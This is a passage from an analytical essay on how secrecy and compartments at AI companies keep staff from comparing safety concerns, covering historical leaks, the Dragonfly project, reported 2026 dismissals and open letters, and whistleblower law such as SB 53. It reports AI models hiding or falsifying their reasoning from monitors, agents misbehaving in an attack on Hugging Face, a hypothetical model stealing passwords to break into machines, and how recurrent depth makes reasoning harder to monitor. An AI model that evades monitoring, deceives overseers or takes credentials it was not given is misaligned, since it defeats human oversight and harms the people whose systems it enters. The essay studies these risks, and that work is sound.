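However, the three leaks are not equally strong evidence against sharing. Manning's is the clearest, because agencies had deliberately made the cables available to people like her. Snowden and Teixeira got much of their access through their work with computer systems. A technician may be able to open a file that no analyst outside a small compartment can read, and stricter limits on what analysts may see would not have changed that.

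None of the three needed the ability to copy so much, either. An analyst looking for a connection may have to search thousands of reports, but she rarely has to take them home. The US government could have limited copying and watched for large downloads while leaving the reports open to read. After Manning's leaks, it ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats.

Those programmes did not stop Teixeira, partly because the evidence about him was split among his colleagues. Split evidence can therefore cause leaks as well as accidents. An Air Force investigation found that several people in his unit had each noticed some of his suspicious behaviour, and that a few who knew more had deliberately not reported everything they knew. The unit had enough information to stop him months earlier.

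### Applying this to AI companies

AI companies are private employers, so they can't do much of what Groves did on the Manhattan Project. When investigators found people at the Berkeley laboratory passing information to the Soviets, the Army drafted some of them and posted them where it could watch them. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, and officials asked workers to accept secrecy out of loyalty to the men at the front. An AI company can dismiss or sue someone, but its staff go home at night, have friends at rival firms and can take another job. They also know roughly what their company is building and can read about the risks of AI in a newspaper, so they are much better placed than workers at Oak Ridge were to suspect that something is wrong.

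But easy movement between jobs also gives AI companies a reason to restrict methods, even among people they trust completely. Groves could expect most of his scientists to stay until the war ended, whereas an AI company has to assume that a researcher who knows a valuable method today may work for a competitor next year.

Some of what went wrong didn't depend on the war or on government power. Officials at Oak Ridge could call a petition a security risk because it mentioned a secret, and a company can say the same about an internal letter that names an unreleased model. Rotblat's cover story required only that a superior insist on it and that he agree. The commission's criticism of need-to-know also applies to AI, perhaps more strongly, because nobody can list in advance every way a new model might misbehave. The Los Alamos scientists argued for open discussion on the same grounds.

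But sharing information may reveal much less at an AI company than it did at Oak Ridge. Physicists at Los Alamos already understood slow neutrons, so once they knew what the plant was doing, they could calculate how much uranium was safe to keep together. The tester and the training engineer could tell each other everything they know and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, because the science that would settle the question doesn't exist yet.

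The cases are also a biased sample. People remember Oak Ridge, Chernobyl, Manning and Snowden because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Compartments that hid nothing important and widely shared reports that never leaked get less attention. These cases can show how compartments hide dangers and how wide sharing leads to leaks, but not how often either happens. Even the Manhattan Project can be read in more than one way, since it built a bomb in three years and kept it secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union.

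## Have staff at AI companies been able to compare concerns?

More than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly shared their worries about how fast AI is advancing. There is much less evidence that they can compare what they know about a particular model or project. Several cases suggest that companies have hindered such comparisons, but the evidence varies widely in quality, and the best-documented case isn't about an AI model.

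### Google's search engine for China

Google told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have censored subjects such as human rights and protest. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), some of those employees heard that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the project with colleagues outside it. Executives often discussed it only verbally and took no notes in high-level meetings.

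People on the project couldn't talk freely to each other either. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer whose job was to write its privacy review, said that managers discouraged teams from communicating, even about technical problems, except through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's operations in China. Zunger called this highly unusual, because people working together on other very confidential Google projects talked openly.

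Zunger and his colleagues still wrote a report of more than a dozen pages, which concluded that China would expect Google to act as part of its policing and surveillance system. He planned to discuss it with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The meeting took place in June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team, so they missed it.

Staff had no way to check what Google's leaders thought. Beaumont told them that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, wanted the company to return to China. They were instructed not to raise the subject with Brin, who later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly until The Intercept revealed it. An employee with doubts therefore had reason to think that someone very senior had already considered those doubts.

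All this comes from four people who worked on Dragonfly. Zunger spoke under his own name, and the other three supported his account of how Beaumont treated the reviewers. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions. But Google executive Caesar Sengupta wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Gallagher (2018), who reported the story, points out in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Sengupta had a leading role in the project.

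This is fairly good evidence that secrecy rules kept staff from comparing concerns, and some evidence that Google intended that effect. One employee said executives' biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow the work. Keeping Google's own security team out of meetings also suggests intent, since a company worried about theft would have little reason to do so.

Dragonfly is a less reliable guide to how companies handle a dangerous AI model, because it was a search product and most employees could judge the human rights objections to it without technical evidence. But separating teams and threatening people with dismissal would work just as well when a company is developing a model.

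Google kept Dragonfly secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Employees who opposed the project then staged protests inside the company. Members of the privacy team later complained that Google had kept a data analysis system for Dragonfly secret from them. Google shut the system down, which effectively ended work on the search engine, according to GigaLaw's *Google Shuts Down Project for Censored Search Engine in China* (2018), which summarizes further reporting by The Intercept (2018). US senators and the vice president had also criticized the project by then, so the complaint may not have been the only cause. Still, the privacy team could not have complained about the system while it was secret from them.

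### The method behind Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with recurrent depth, a technique that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Training and design methods like this one are the secrets AI companies most want to keep.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model solves harder problems by writing notes to itself and reading them back. These notes are called its chain of thought, and staff can read them to look for signs of cheating or deception. A model with recurrent depth runs its intermediate results through the same layers of computation several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning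 between notes, where nobody can read it.

Investigators rely on those notes. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said reading them was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators had pieced together July's attack on Hugging Face. A tester who didn't know about the technique might trust Astra's notes too much.

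OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in a single step, so by this measure Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that the model used recurrence. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the recurrence to keep the reasoning legible.

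It is unclear how many people inside OpenAI knew about the technique before September. The Information's technical details came from one anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Several researchers knew enough to defend the design soon after the story appeared, including safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Researchers inside OpenAI also shared outsiders' worry that rivals would push the technique further, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), which summarizes the original report. It is unknown whether a tester on another team could have found out about the technique by asking. Astra is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI hid the method from its own employees, though it is good evidence that the company kept a method that matters for safety from the public.

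The technique itself was also public, but outsiders did not know that OpenAI had decided to build a model that used it. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* (2026), a blog post by a developer of auditing software, traces the idea to 2016 and notes that anyone could already download a small Chinese model that used it. A July 2025 paper, with Korbak as first author and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had warned that models of this kind might not need to put their reasoning into words. It recommended that developers document any decision to build one.

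The Astra story suggests that Conjecture had reason to fear drawing attention to techniques that others had already published. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might follow OpenAI and go further. But rivals could follow OpenAI's example only once they knew about it. Whoever spoke to The Information alerted competitors as well as outside safety experts, whereas competitors would have learned nothing from a discussion among OpenAI's own staff.

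### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third member of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently.

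The three gave their accounts on social media a week later. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quote them.

| Former employee | Role at OpenAI | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | That it was because of the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
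| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher who worked on preserving the ability to monitor models | That OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | That she had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

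OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking up. It first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it had carried out a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

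OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Balesni thinks the stated reasons are a pretext, and the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Without specifics, nobody outside can check either account, and both might be partly true. People who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive material all the time, so they have more chances than most to break a rule, and a manager who wanted to get rid of them for other reasons could more easily find a violation.

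In the four-page letter they published on October 8, they wrote that the dismissals and the way OpenAI talked about them had left current employees "afraid to speak". Wang added that she was hearing of vague rumours inside the company meant to discredit the three. These claims come from former employees with a grievance, and don't show how many current employees became afraid or what they stopped saying.

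Some plausibly became more careful, even if OpenAI's account is entirely right. If employees knew that a colleague had been fired for emailing a secret training recipe to an outsider, they could easily avoid doing the same. If they know only that the firing involved "sensitive information", they may avoid discussing anything sensitive, even with colleagues who have permission to hear it. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for not publishing details about former staff, but employees then have to guess what they are allowed to share.

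Korbak and Balesni describe being dismissed over talking to outsiders, and Wang over an email account. None of the three describes being dismissed for telling a colleague something. The dismissals are therefore only indirect evidence about whether staff can compare concerns with each other, and most of that evidence is the reported fear.

An older OpenAI dispute bears more directly on conversations inside the company, though it rests on one man's account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager, wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 and, by his account, said it was for leaking other information. He called the dismissal politically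 motivated. The company told reporters that the concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star. If he is right about the warning, OpenAI disciplined an employee for taking a security concern to its own board, which was presumably entitled to hear it.

The October 2026 letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, in November the company named METR as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access inside the company.

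### Signing without giving a name

These disputes were about individuals, but two letters in 2026 let large numbers of employees find out about each other. The first came in February, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI to get them to allow these uses.

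Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their argument that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

That is close to Chwe's description of a coordination problem. A Google engineer may be willing to oppose the contract if OpenAI's engineers will too, but not if OpenAI is about to accept it and take the business. A private assurance from a friend at OpenAI would help him a little. With a public list, he can see that many OpenAI employees have signed, and he knows they can see the Google signatures too.

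The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified that each signer worked at one of the two companies but let people sign without publishing their names. More than 200 employees had signed when Axios published its story. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported that over 450 had signed, almost 400 of them at Google, and that about half had stayed anonymous.

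Without verification, an anonymous list is weak evidence, because one person could sign fifty times or a rival could invent signatures. If the organizers check each signer, readers who trust them can rely on the total. Officials looked up who had signed Szilard's petition, but management cannot do that with an anonymous list. Signers still have to trust the organizers with their identities, and a leak could expose them all. An anonymous signature is also less useful to a colleague than a name, because she learns that somebody at OpenAI agrees with her but can't ask him why.

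The letter's signers had an easier task than most worried employees, because the Pentagon's demands were already in the news and signing revealed only their own opinion. The 400 signers were about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company. On the Friday after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced him.

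### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI automates AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that work. The statement had far more support than a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those employees complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

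*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Almost half were Anthropic employees. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by August 2.

Most signers had therefore joined by the end of the first day, and fewer than 200 more people added their names to the public list over the next five days. That increase might have been larger if hundreds of employees had been waiting to see whether others would sign. But the organizers may have told people privately who else was signing, and the first day's total could include people who signed within hours of seeing the list.

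Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's employees had signed the open letter by that evening, using employee counts from LinkedIn. Zvi reports Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
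| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn data depends on what people write in their profiles, and the figure for Google DeepMind is too high because the Google signers include some who work elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. The shares also don't measure how many employees were worried. Some who didn't sign may have disagreed, but others may not have seen the statement in time or may have wanted something stronger. Zvi thinks the organizers concentrated on well-known people, and he notes that a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed.

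At OpenAI, 350 people signed, more than enough to make a colleague feel less alone. But an employee who reads that 3.3% signed might conclude that the other 96.7% are unconcerned, when many of them may just have been busy. Neel Nanda, a Google researcher who signed, wrote that he was glad this was "consensus across labs". That may be true of the people he knows, but signatures from 4% of staff aren't enough to show a consensus.

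John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list can create that common knowledge. Before July, an OpenAI researcher might have known that some people at Anthropic wanted a way to slow down. Afterwards, she could see 533 of them on a list and knew that they could see the 330 from OpenAI.

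Schulman, however, meant coordination between companies and governments. The statement contains no requests to employers and no mention of a particular model or test. Its wording is broad enough for people with very different worries to sign. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that there should be a plan. Another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping.

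Nate Soares of MIRI complained about this ambiguity. He suspected that many signers took "emerging risks" to mean that AI might wipe out humanity, while an ordinary reader would think of models that hack other companies. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the drafters had been right to choose it, because a blunter statement would have had fewer signatures. Both can be right, because a vague statement is useful for finding out how many people are uneasy but not what they are uneasy about.

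Signing also took little courage, at least towards an employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and both companies endorsed the statement. An employee who adds her name under her boss's hasn't shown that she would oppose him, so the list is weak evidence about whether staff can dissent. It may still have helped, because people judge a large group by its most visible members, as Miller found, and here some of the most visible members were saying that they were worried.

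Even so, 267 people stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employer because they expected its view to change. Others may have wanted to avoid arguments with people who would dislike the statement, such as the "accelerationist followers" McCoy felt a need to reassure.

Wang was among the signers, and the letter she later wrote with Korbak and Balesni credits her with coining "pacing". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, also signed. About two months later, OpenAI escorted Wang's colleague Korbak out of the building in a dispute over what he had told an evaluator. Although the signers agreed about the general danger, people at OpenAI evidently still disagreed about what they could say about their own work.

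### Arguments over unreleased models

In November, reporting about particular models came closer to the sort of concern a company would want to keep secret. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of November 24, drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to these people, researchers were finding the models difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a false version of it.

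Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, others wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. This is better evidence of open disagreement than either letter, because it concerns decisions the employers still had to make and includes opinions that executives would not want to endorse. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and those who knew most about the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

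OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the debate was taking place.

The story also appeared nearly eight weeks after news of the dismissals at OpenAI. If the dismissals frightened people there, they evidently didn't stop staff at the two companies from talking to the press. But Mills's sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the companies. Someone willing to talk to a reporter anonymously might still be afraid to raise the same point in a meeting.

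Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the roughly 16,000 whom LinkedIn listed at Anthropic and OpenAI in July. They may all have belonged to a few research teams that already knew each other's views. An engineer in another part of OpenAI could have learned from Axios, rather than from anyone at work, that colleagues wanted to stop training new models. That would have helped her somewhat, but the article didn't include their names or the test results that had persuaded them.

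### When the details come out

Staff have shared their general worries much more widely than specific evidence. A signer of the July statement could say that AI was moving too fast without mentioning anything confidential, but to explain why a particular model worried her, she might have to describe a test result or a training method, which companies restrict. OpenAI's information tents restricted access to whole projects, and a former engineer, Calvin French-Owen, described Slack workspaces with layers of permissions to keep information separate, according to Gizmodo.

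Specific evidence has sometimes reached many people, but usually after something had already gone wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Their report, published in late August, described how large the attack was and how badly the AI agents had behaved, so any OpenAI employee could read it and discuss it with colleagues. It would have been more useful to compare the early signs of trouble weeks before the attack, when there was still time to prevent it. In the Astra case, Pachocki gave a figure for the depth of the model's computation only after The Information had published its story. Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from a news site.

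This record is incomplete, and the gaps probably make companies look worse than they are. If a tester asks the training team about an odd result and gets a helpful answer, no reporter hears about it. There may be thousands of such conversations for every dispute that becomes news. But the record also misses cases where two employees each hold half of the evidence and never speak, because even they don't know it happened.

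It is also hard to tell how well employees judge each other's worries, because the letters and the Axios story didn't cover this. Following Prentice and Miller, a company could ask its staff what they think of a planned release and what they guess their colleagues think. If 60% wanted a delay but the average guess was 20%, the staff would be making the same mistake as the Princeton students. A list of signatures can't show this, because it records what signers were willing to say but not what they thought their colleagues would say.

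## What may an employee lawfully tell a colleague, a regulator or an outside expert?

In the United States, whether an employee may lawfully share a concern depends more on whom she tells than on how serious the danger is. The law protects her fairly well if she tells a regulator, but much less if she tells a colleague or an outside expert.

Ruth, an invented employee, tests models at a large AI company in San Francisco. In 4 runs out of 200, a new model copied passwords it found during an unrelated task. It never used them, so this may just be clumsy record-keeping. Another team, whose work Ruth isn't cleared to see, tests whether models try to get into other machines on the company's network. That team has postponed its report twice, and Ruth suspects the team has seen the model log in somewhere with a password nobody gave it. If she is right, the model is collecting passwords and using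 them to break in.

### Telling a colleague

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the US the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. They may tell each other what they earn, complain about their hours or plan a joint letter to management, and their employer cannot lawfully punish them for it. The Act probably protects Ruth and a tester on the other team if they discuss the long weeks before a release, or whether the company punishes people who object.

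The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947, reasoning that employers are entitled to the loyalty of people who exercise authority on their behalf. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on whether they use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, among other powers, and not on their job title. A team lead who decides who tests what may therefore be unprotected, and leads are often the people who hear from more than one team. An engineer who directs only AI agents is probably not a supervisor, because the definition refers to other employees.

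The subject of the conversation is a bigger problem for Ruth. The Act protects employees who are acting in their interests as employees, and a danger to the public may not count as one of those interests. In a 2004 case, Waters of Orchard Park, the board that enforces the Act held that two nurses weren't protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned about the residents and not their own working conditions. By that reasoning, two testers who discuss whether a model might attack strangers' computers are probably unprotected too. They would have a better argument if the danger also affected their own work, for example if managers wanted them to approve tests they had no time to finish. The board's interpretations tend to shift with its membership, so this could change.

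Even a protected conversation doesn't entitle employees to pass on trade secrets. Under a need-to-know policy, a colleague who hasn't been cleared for the information is an unauthorised recipient, even if she has signed the same nondisclosure agreement. If Ruth describes her result to the other tester, the information stays inside the company, so a charge of trade secret theft seems unlikely. But Ruth may have broken company policy, and most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

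### Telling a regulator

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that this immunity does not cover disclosures to competitors, the media or the public. They also argue that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, although the method behind it may be.

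Some staff don't know they can take concerns to the government. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that they knew of no government channel and believed using one would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

The immunity applies only when a person is reporting or helping to investigate a suspected violation of law, and many of the things people fear from AI models are not illegal. It also doesn't stop an employer from firing that person. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids retaliation, but only for reports of suspected violations.

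California went further in September 2025 with SB 53, which lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count may have changed since.

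Only a "covered employee" may report such a danger under SB 53. According to FindLaw's definitions, this means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Ruth probably qualifies, since her job is to test models for danger. The training engineer who chose the grader in the earlier story might not. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people and certain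 threats (San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*).

The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A model that breaks into machines with stolen passwords is doing one of these things. But Ruth can't tell whether anyone would be hurt from the four odd runs she has.

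Ruth might find it easier to report a violation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it forbids materially misleading statements about those risks. If she reasonably believed her company had skipped a test it had promised in its framework, she could report that without estimating how many people might die. Any other employee, covered or not, could do the same.

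Under the law as published by FindLaw, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The company is not allowed to have a policy or contract that prevents these reports, so its need-to-know rules cannot block them.

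Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share all reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

If Ruth sued over retaliation, she would have to show that her report contributed to it. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. But LawAI found that an employee can use the anonymous channel if she acts in good faith, whereas protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. Ruth could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if someone worked out that she wrote the report. Compartments make her easier to identify, because perhaps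 only six people have seen her result.

Staff in Europe have broader rights on paper. From August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, trainees and former staff, as well as colleagues who help someone make a report. Reports can include reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them, so a company that ignores a danger may well be breaching the Act. However, the directive doesn't cover dangers that breach no EU law, and employees rely on the national laws that implement it. These rights would help a tester in Paris more than Ruth, whose employment contract is Californian.

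There is still no equivalent US federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). But a 50 to 46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version of that bill to the floor, and by mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to the watchdog group POGO. Congress had apparently not passed the protections in either form by early December 2026. Senators were also negotiating a separate AI bill that would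 override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it overrode SB 53, Californian staff could lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

### Telling an outside expert

Ruth might prefer to ask someone at METR or a university whether her four runs mean anything. Neither SB 53 nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her a right to do this, because an independent expert is usually neither an official nor a lawyer. What she may say depends on her nondisclosure agreement and any agreement between her company and the expert's organization. She can talk about published research and her own opinions. She could also ask what it would mean if some model collected passwords, but an expert who knows where she works may guess that she means her company's model.

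A company can give permission in advance, as OpenAI has done for its embedded assessors. It can also relax its contracts, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it dropped exit terms that stopped former staff from criticizing it. But the company writes the permission and usually interprets it. After OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote to ask what the three had shared and why it was a fireable offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). An employee should be able to find out what she could be fired for sharing before she speaks to an evaluator.

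Federal policy has done little to change this. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which companies promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Koch (2026) objects in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that a company in a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. Evaluators also have reason to be careful, because SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation if they report a danger themselves.

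If the government classifies the information, the company can no longer give permission on its own. The expert would need a security clearance and an official need to know, and telling someone who lacks either could be a crime. This applies even to a colleague at the next desk. Ruth would also have to be careful with a regulator or her own lawyer, because the trade secret immunity doesn't authorize disclosing classified material. She could still report through official channels to people cleared to hear it.

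Classification probably affects few test results so far. The 2009 executive order on classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private company's result doesn't become classified just because it is alarming. Results from work for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency may be classified.

### Could the two results ever meet?

Ruth can lawfully tell several people, but most of them could find the other team's result only if someone else took a further step.

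| Whom Ruth tells | Her main protection | How the other team's result might come out |
|---|---|---|
| A tester on the other team | Possibly SB 53 | The tester recognizes the pattern and is willing to answer |
| Her manager | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause | The manager asks the other team's lead, who agrees to share it |
| The anonymous channel | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause | The investigator asks the other team, or it also files a report |
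| The attorney general | SB 53, plus trade secret immunity if she suspects a violation | The other team also reports, or officials question the company |
| Her own lawyer | Trade secret immunity, if she suspects a violation | The lawyer helps her make a report |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company has agreed to | The evaluator has access to both compartments |

The first row comes closest to giving Ruth a lawful way to share her concern with a colleague in another compartment. SB 53 protects a report to another covered employee with authority to "discover" a problem, and discovering such problems is arguably the other testers' job. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court, and a company could reply that a tester's authority covers only her own compartment. Ruth would also need reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger before she spoke, and she may not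 have it without the other team's result. If the company hides who works in the other compartment, she also won't know whom to approach.

Staff may not need to find each other if everyone reports to one office, because someone there can put the reports together. SB 53 gives this some support, since a company's directors must see all the reports from the anonymous channel every quarter. A director could then notice that one report mentions copied passwords and another an unexplained login.

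This works only if both teams report. If each independently has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance that both do is 9%. If the office asks other teams about related results as soon as it receives one report, and they answer honestly, one report is enough and the chance of success rises to 51%. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't require the company to ask other teams or to tell Ruth whether anyone else has reported. Quarterly sharing may also be too slow if the release is next month.

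A regulator is less able to connect the reports. Ruth may write to the attorney general while the other tester tells her manager or a federal agency, and companies send their own incident reports to another California office, the Office of Emergency Services. According to LawAI, the attorney general also has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law. The attorney general's office may be getting better at recognizing technical connections, since it announced in 2025 that it was hiring an AI expert (Ganz and Koch, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*).

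State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the attorney general to report every year, from January 1, 2027, on the disclosures from covered employees that it has reviewed. SB 53 calls for the information to be anonymized and combined, so Ruth might learn that other people had raised concerns, but not that one of them worked in her own office.

Aviation is a useful comparison because it has both a whistleblower law and an established regulator. Wilson and colleagues write that whistleblowers at Boeing had each seen different safety hazards but "were unaware of each other", so they couldn't present the whole story. Ten more employees came forward publicly after one of the whistleblowers, Joshua Dean, died. This account comes from advocates for stronger laws, and regulators may have connected some of the reports in private. But the whistleblowers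 evidently hadn't learned of each other through official channels.

A report can also reach the right people without changing anything. According to the House Democrats' letter that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

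Ruth's safest course is probably to report the four runs to her manager or through the anonymous channel, and ask whether anyone has seen the model use a password it wasn't given. Someone with access to both compartments could answer that without telling her anything else about the other team's work. But she has no legal right to an answer, and in the monthly update the company could say only that it is still investigating.

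## Can staff compare concerns without spreading the secrets?

Ruth needs an answer from someone who has access to both compartments. The 60 worried people in the company of 100 need a number they can all see. A company could provide either without telling its whole staff how it trains its models. Most of the methods for doing this come from outside AI.

### Counting the worried

An anonymous survey is probably the easiest way to address worries that staff haven't shared with each other, as long as everyone gets to see the results. It could have three questions. Should the next release wait? What share of your colleagues do you think would say yes? How many of them would have to say so openly before you would?

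The first two questions would show whether staff are misjudging each other, and the third would show whether an objection could spread. In the version of the 100-person company where some employees are bolder than others, anyone who saw the answers could work out that all 60 worried people would end up speaking, but a verified anonymous letter doesn't collect the information needed to do so.

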